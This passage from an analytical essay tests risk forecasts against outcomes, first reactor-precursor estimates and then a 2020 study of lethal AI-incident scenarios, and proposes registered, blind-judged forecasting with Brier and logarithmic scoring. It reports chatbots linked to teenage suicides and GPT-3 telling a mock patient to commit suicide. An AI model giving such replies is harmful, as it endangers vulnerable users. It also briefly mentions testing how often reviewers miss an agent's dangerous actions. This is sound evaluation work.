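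An estimate can be sound even if the scenario never happens. One forecast put Hurricane Ivan's chance of striking New Orleans at 25%, and a storm with that forecast should miss three times out of four. Checking the forecasters means collecting all the storms with a forecast near 25% and seeing whether about a quarter of them hit.

### What the reactor record can test

Nuclear precursor estimates look much easier to test. Each is a published rate for a stated period, and nobody would overlook a severe accident at a commercial reactor. Minarick and Kukielka (1982), in *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents: 1969–1979*, screened about 19,400 reports and found 169 precursors. Sattison gives their estimate as 2.3 severe core damage accidents per 1,000 reactor-years. For 1980–1981, Cottrell and colleagues found 58 precursors, and the estimate fell to 0.16 per 1,000 reactor-years.

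American reactors ran for roughly 430 reactor-years in the first period and had one such accident, at Three Mile Island in March 1979. That is a rate of 2.3 per 1,000 reactor-years, within Minarick and Kukielka's range of 1.7 to 4.5. This rate can't confirm their estimate, even though the two seem to match, because Three Mile Island was in the sample. William Cottrell, who directed the centre responsible for the study, wrote in its preface that about half of the estimate came from that accident.

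Leaving out Three Mile Island gives a fairer but weak test. In *Interim Research Information Letter 136*, Minogue (1983), who directed research at the NRC, compared the precursor results with risk studies of individual plants, which averaged about 0.3 accidents per 1,000 reactor-years. Minogue judged the two "not inconsistent" once the three worst events (Three Mile Island, the Browns Ferry fire and an instrument failure at Rancho Seco in California) were excluded. The chance of at least one accident in 430 reactor-years is about 12% at a rate of 0.3 per 1,000 and 63% at 2.3 per 1,000. One accident is slightly surprising at the lower rate but doesn't rule that rate out.

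Cottrell recognised the problem and asked in the same preface whether, under the conditions of early 1979, an accident like Three Mile Island should have happened once every four years or once every 100. Cottrell left the question open.

The later record is much longer. From 1980 to 2025, American commercial reactors ran for about 4,500 reactor-years without a severe core damage accident.

| Accidents per 1,000 reactor-years | Expected accidents, 1980–2025 | Chance of none |
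|---|---|---|
| 2.3 (estimate for 1969–1979) | 10.4 | 1 in 31,000 |
| 0.16 (estimate for 1980–1981) | 0.7 | 49% |
| 0.016 (a tenth of that) | 0.07 | 93% |

The rate of 2.3 did not continue. It may still have been right for the 1970s, because plants changed their equipment, procedures and training after Three Mile Island, and Minogue warned against projecting the old figure forward. The rate of 0.16 fits the later record, but so does a rate ten times lower. The 0.16 estimate also covered only 1980–1981, when reactors ran for about 140 reactor-years. The expected number of accidents was therefore 0.02, so two years without an accident could not test the estimate. Cottrell and colleagues could not conclude that all the improvements between the two periods were statistically significant.

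Minogue considered the accident rate the programme's least reliable result and the identification of important events its most reliable. His memo ranks the 52 worst precursors of 1969–1979, which makes it possible to examine the second claim.

The results are mixed. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse in Ohio, as one did during the Three Mile Island accident 18 months later. The Davis-Besse event ranks only about 44th in the table, and a stuck-open valve at Three Mile Island a year before the accident ranks about 50th. Both scored just above the cut-off of one in 1,000. The scores may still have been fair, since Davis-Besse was running at low power when its valve stuck, and unlikely accidents sometimes happen.

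The table is more useful for identifying a troubled plant. Davis-Besse has four of the 52 entries, more than any other reactor. It then had two of the eight worst precursors of 1980–1981, and the NRC's most recent significant precursor, in 2002, also happened there. If the eight 1980–1981 events had been spread at random among about 70 reactors, a reactor named in advance would have had only a 0.6% chance of getting two or more. But nobody named Davis-Besse in advance, and people who search two lists for a pattern usually find one, so the 0.6% figure makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

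### A hindcast of the 2020 AI study

A *hindcast* applies a method to data up to a past date and compares the result with what happened afterwards. The best AI study to test this way is the 2020 one by Aliman and colleagues, who kept eight clusters of incidents for which they could imagine a plausible lethal version. They gave no probabilities, so a hindcast can only test whether they picked the right dangers.

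The result depends on what counts as a match. Under the strict rule, someone must have died in the way the scenario describes, and AI must clearly have played a part. Under the loose rule, a death only has to fit the cluster's general theme, with a plausible role for AI. The table lists prominent cases from 2021–2026 rather than the results of a systematic search, so it may omit some matches.

| Cluster | Closest event | Strict rule | Loose rule |
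|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment and blackmail | A 16-year-old in Kentucky died by suicide in 2025 after blackmailers sent him an AI-generated nude image of himself | Hit | Hit |
| Disinformation | Gunmen killed an Ethiopian professor in 2021 after Facebook users posted false accusations, which his family says the site's algorithm promoted | Undecidable | Hit |
| Sexual voyeurism | The Kentucky case again | Undecidable | Hit |
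| Malicious AI research | None found | Miss | Miss |
| Doubt about what is real | No death that anyone could clearly attribute to it | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| Attacks on deployed AI | None found | Miss | Miss |
| Social pressure on AI-driven social media | A ten-year-old in Pennsylvania died in 2021 after trying a "blackout challenge" that, according to her mother's lawsuit, TikTok had recommended | Miss | Hit |
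| Failures in unforeseen conditions | A Tesla in its "Full Self-Driving" mode killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2023 while driving into low sun | Miss | Hit |

The strict rule gives one hit, four misses and three undecidable cases. The loose rule gives five hits, two misses and one undecidable case.

The blackmail scenario was a good prediction. Aliman and colleagues specifically described suicides after deepfake sextortion, which they said was technically feasible but had not yet happened. The disinformation case is much less clear. Aliman and colleagues imagined AI-generated material driving believers in a conspiracy theory to kill, but in Ethiopia people wrote the posts, and the algorithm's role is disputed. People shared AI-generated images during the 2024 British riots, but the riots killed nobody, and the most damaging falsehood was a made-up name for a murder suspect.

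Some of the loose hits barely count as hits. The Tesla crash, for example, matches only the heading of the unforeseen-conditions scenario, which was about medical AI in a deadlier pandemic. The cluster about doubt has a different problem in that it is hard to imagine an event that would prove it wrong.

Disasters that fall outside the eight clusters matter as much to this test as those that match one. In February 2024 a 14-year-old in Florida died by suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot from Character.AI, and in April 2025 a 16-year-old in California did so after long conversations with ChatGPT. Both families sued. The closest cluster in the 2020 study covered persuasive AI and people's tendency to see minds in machines, but the researchers had dropped it because they found no plausible lethal version. They had also dropped a cluster on espionage and AI-supported profiling.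 In April 2024 the magazine *+972* reported that the Israeli military had used an AI system called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as bombing targets. The military denied using an AI system that identifies militants.

Under the loose rule, five of the eight clusters that the researchers kept turned out to be lethal, as did two of the seven that they dropped. A random pick of eight from the fifteen would do at least that well 21% of the time. That figure rises to 38% if the Kentucky death counts only once, and falls to 8% if the Lavender report doesn't count. None of these results is good evidence of skill, though with only fifteen clusters, even a fairly skilful selection could look like luck.

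The lethal threshold also excluded AI-assisted fraud, such as the $243,000 voice-cloning case, and this danger grew quickly. In 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup paid out about $25 million, roughly 100 times as much, after a video call with deepfaked colleagues. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) reports that malicious uses of AI, particularly scams and disinformation, have risen eightfold since 2022, faster than any other type of incident in the AI Incident Database. An analyst who had set the threshold in dollars would have kept the fraud cluster and could now count it as a clearly successful prediction.

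### Would a simple list have done as well?

An analyst in 2020 could have skipped the counterfactuals and listed ways in which people had already died:

- crashes of cars that were partly driving themselves, as in Florida in 2016 and Arizona in 2018;
- suicides after sextortion;
- mob killings after online rumours, as in India in 2018;
- self-harm by teenagers after social media had shown them harmful material.

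The forecast would have been that all of these would happen again, with more AI involved. All four entries are hits under the loose rule, and the sextortion entry is also a hit under the strict rule, but this list leaves out the chatbot deaths too. On this evidence, imagining worse versions of incidents added little to what people already knew.

The comparison isn't entirely fair to Aliman and colleagues, because it is easy to write a good list for 2020 with hindsight. But they cited some of the same evidence, including research on sextortion and suicide, and the case of a man who fired a rifle in a pizzeria in 2016 because of a false conspiracy theory.

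Counterfactuals should be most useful before anyone has died, and the chatbot deaths did have a precursor. In October 2020 the French company Nabla tested the language model GPT-3 as a medical assistant. When a mock patient asked whether to commit suicide, it replied, "I think you should." Replacing the mock patient with a real one is about the smallest change an analyst could make. But this example has the same flaw as Woo's. It stands out because of what happened later, and nobody has counted the other alarming chatbot replies from 2020 that led to no harm.

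### Designing a fair test

A proper test has to remove the freedom to choose cases and matching rules afterwards. Researchers could start one now:

1. Choose a cut-off date, such as January 1, 2027, and use only incident records that exist by then.
2. Publish every scenario in a time-stamped file, with a level of harm, a deadline, a matching rule and a probability.
3. Ask other forecasters for probabilities for the same scenarios, based only on how often such events happened in the past.
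4. Ask another group for a simple list of known harms and register that too.
5. After the deadline, mix all the scenarios together, remove the names of the people who wrote them, and have two judges separately decide which ones came true.
6. Score all the forecasters in the same way.

For a hindcast, the date an incident was added to the database matters more than the date it happened. Editors sometimes add old incidents after a newer one draws attention to them, so a database of "incidents before 2021" may include some that nobody had noticed in 2020.

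Blind judging prevents the kind of generous matching that linked two different Turkish faults. Judges who don't know which scenarios came from the near-miss analysts can't favour them, though they may still be too lenient. Judges also need a list of events to compare with the scenarios. Booth describes a tool by Simon Mylius and colleagues that uses a language model to sort reports in the AI Incident Database by type of harm and severity. The tool could produce that list, but the researchers haven't fully validated it yet.

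The most common scoring rule for such forecasts is the *Brier score*. If *p* is the probability given to a scenario and *o* is 1 if it came true and 0 if it didn't, the score is (*p* − *o*)², averaged over all scenarios. Lower scores are better. Forecasters get the best expected score by giving their honest probabilities, so they have no incentive to exaggerate.

Suppose researchers register 20 scenarios, and the near-miss analyst considers five of them especially likely. Two of those five come true, and so does one of the other 15. The table compares the analyst with someone who uses only the past rate and with an alarmist who ranks the scenarios the same way as the analyst but gives them much higher probabilities. The last column shows the chance that a forecaster rated a randomly chosen scenario that came true above a randomly chosen one that didn't, with ties counting as half.

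| Forecaster | Probability for the five | Probability for the 15 | Brier score | Ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-miss analyst | 40% | 5% | 0.107 | 75% |
| Past rate only | 10% | 10% | 0.130 | 50% |
| Alarmist | 80% | 30% | 0.188 | 75% |

The analyst's score is 18% better than the score from the past rate. The alarmist ranks the scenarios as well as the analyst does, so checking only the ranking would miss that the alarmist's probabilities are too high. The alarmist scores worst of all because those probabilities imply 8.5 disasters and only three happened.

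The Brier score works badly for very rare events. Suppose a disaster happens after one forecaster gave it a chance of one in 1,000 and another gave it one in 100,000. Their Brier scores are 0.998 and almost 1, although the second forecaster thought the disaster was 100 times less likely. The *logarithmic score* separates them better. If *p* is the forecast probability, the score is −ln *p* for an event that happens, or 6.9 and 11.5 here, and −ln(1 − *p*) for one that doesn't. It also gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigned zero probability to a disaster that happens.

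### Too few disasters to score

No scoring rule can make up for a lack of events. Suppose one analyst expects an AI disaster of a certain size once every ten years and another expects one once a century. The chance of five years without such a disaster is 61% under the first estimate and 95% under the second, so five years without one would favour the second estimate by odds of only about 1.6 to 1. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take 33 years without a disaster, and by then neither estimate would describe the AI systems in use.

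Conditional probabilities are somewhat easier to test because near misses are more common. The low, central and high estimates for the Hugging Face incident were 0.2%, 3.2% and 23%. If the high estimate were right, the chance that 20 comparable incidents would all end without severe harm would be 0.5%, so that result would make the high estimate very doubtful. The chance would be 52% under the central estimate and 96% under the low one, so those two would remain hard to tell apart.

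Researchers can get more data by testing forecasts of smaller losses. An AI company might have 50 incidents a year that cost over $10,000 and only one that costs over $10 million. If analysts predict that 20% of incidents will cost over $10,000 and the real share is 60%, readers have little reason to trust their figures for larger losses. An accurate forecast at $10,000 would tell readers less about those figures than an inaccurate one, because a company's worst losses may have different causes from its ordinary ones.

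Analysts can also test single branches of an event tree. An analyst who predicts that human reviewers will miss 5% of an agent's dangerous actions can check this within weeks by planting some. If several branches prove accurate, the final estimate is more believable, but it could still be far off if the barriers tend to fail together.

### Models that already know what happened

Waiting for disasters is slow, so researchers may want to run large hindcasts with language models. A model could read reports of thousands of incidents from before 2021, describe worse ways each could have gone, and assign probabilities to those outcomes. The researchers could then compare its estimates with the incidents that occurred from 2021 to 2025.

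A current model can distort this test because its training data includes news from those years. Given the $243,000 voice fraud, it may suggest a scenario in which a finance worker joins a video call with fake colleagues because it was trained on stories about Arup. Telling the model to pretend that it is 2020 doesn't remove this information. The leak can also be hard to spot, since a model that never names Arup may still give fraud by video call a higher probability than a well-informed person in 2020 would have.

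Researchers can look for leakage by comparing how many of the model's scenarios match events before and after the date its training data end. If 30 of 100 scenarios match events in the two years before that date and only 10 match events in the two years after, the model was probably reproducing some of the earlier events from its training data. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the later period may have been harder to predict.

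Researchers could use an older model whose training data end before the incidents used in the test. GPT-3's training data, for example, end in 2019, before any of the incidents in the table of AI deaths. But GPT-3 is far weaker than current models, so a poor result might reflect its limited ability rather than a fault in the method. Search tools can also expose an older model to later information, because a web page about a 2019 incident may include a later update. To prevent this, researchers would have to give the model a fixed archive of documents saved before the cut-off date.

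Language models are more useful for forecasting events that haven't happened yet. Researchers could register a model's scenarios today alongside those of human analysts, and its training data couldn't include the outcomes. They would still have to freeze the model's forecasts on the cut-off date, since a version updated in 2028 would have reports of 2027 incidents in its training data.
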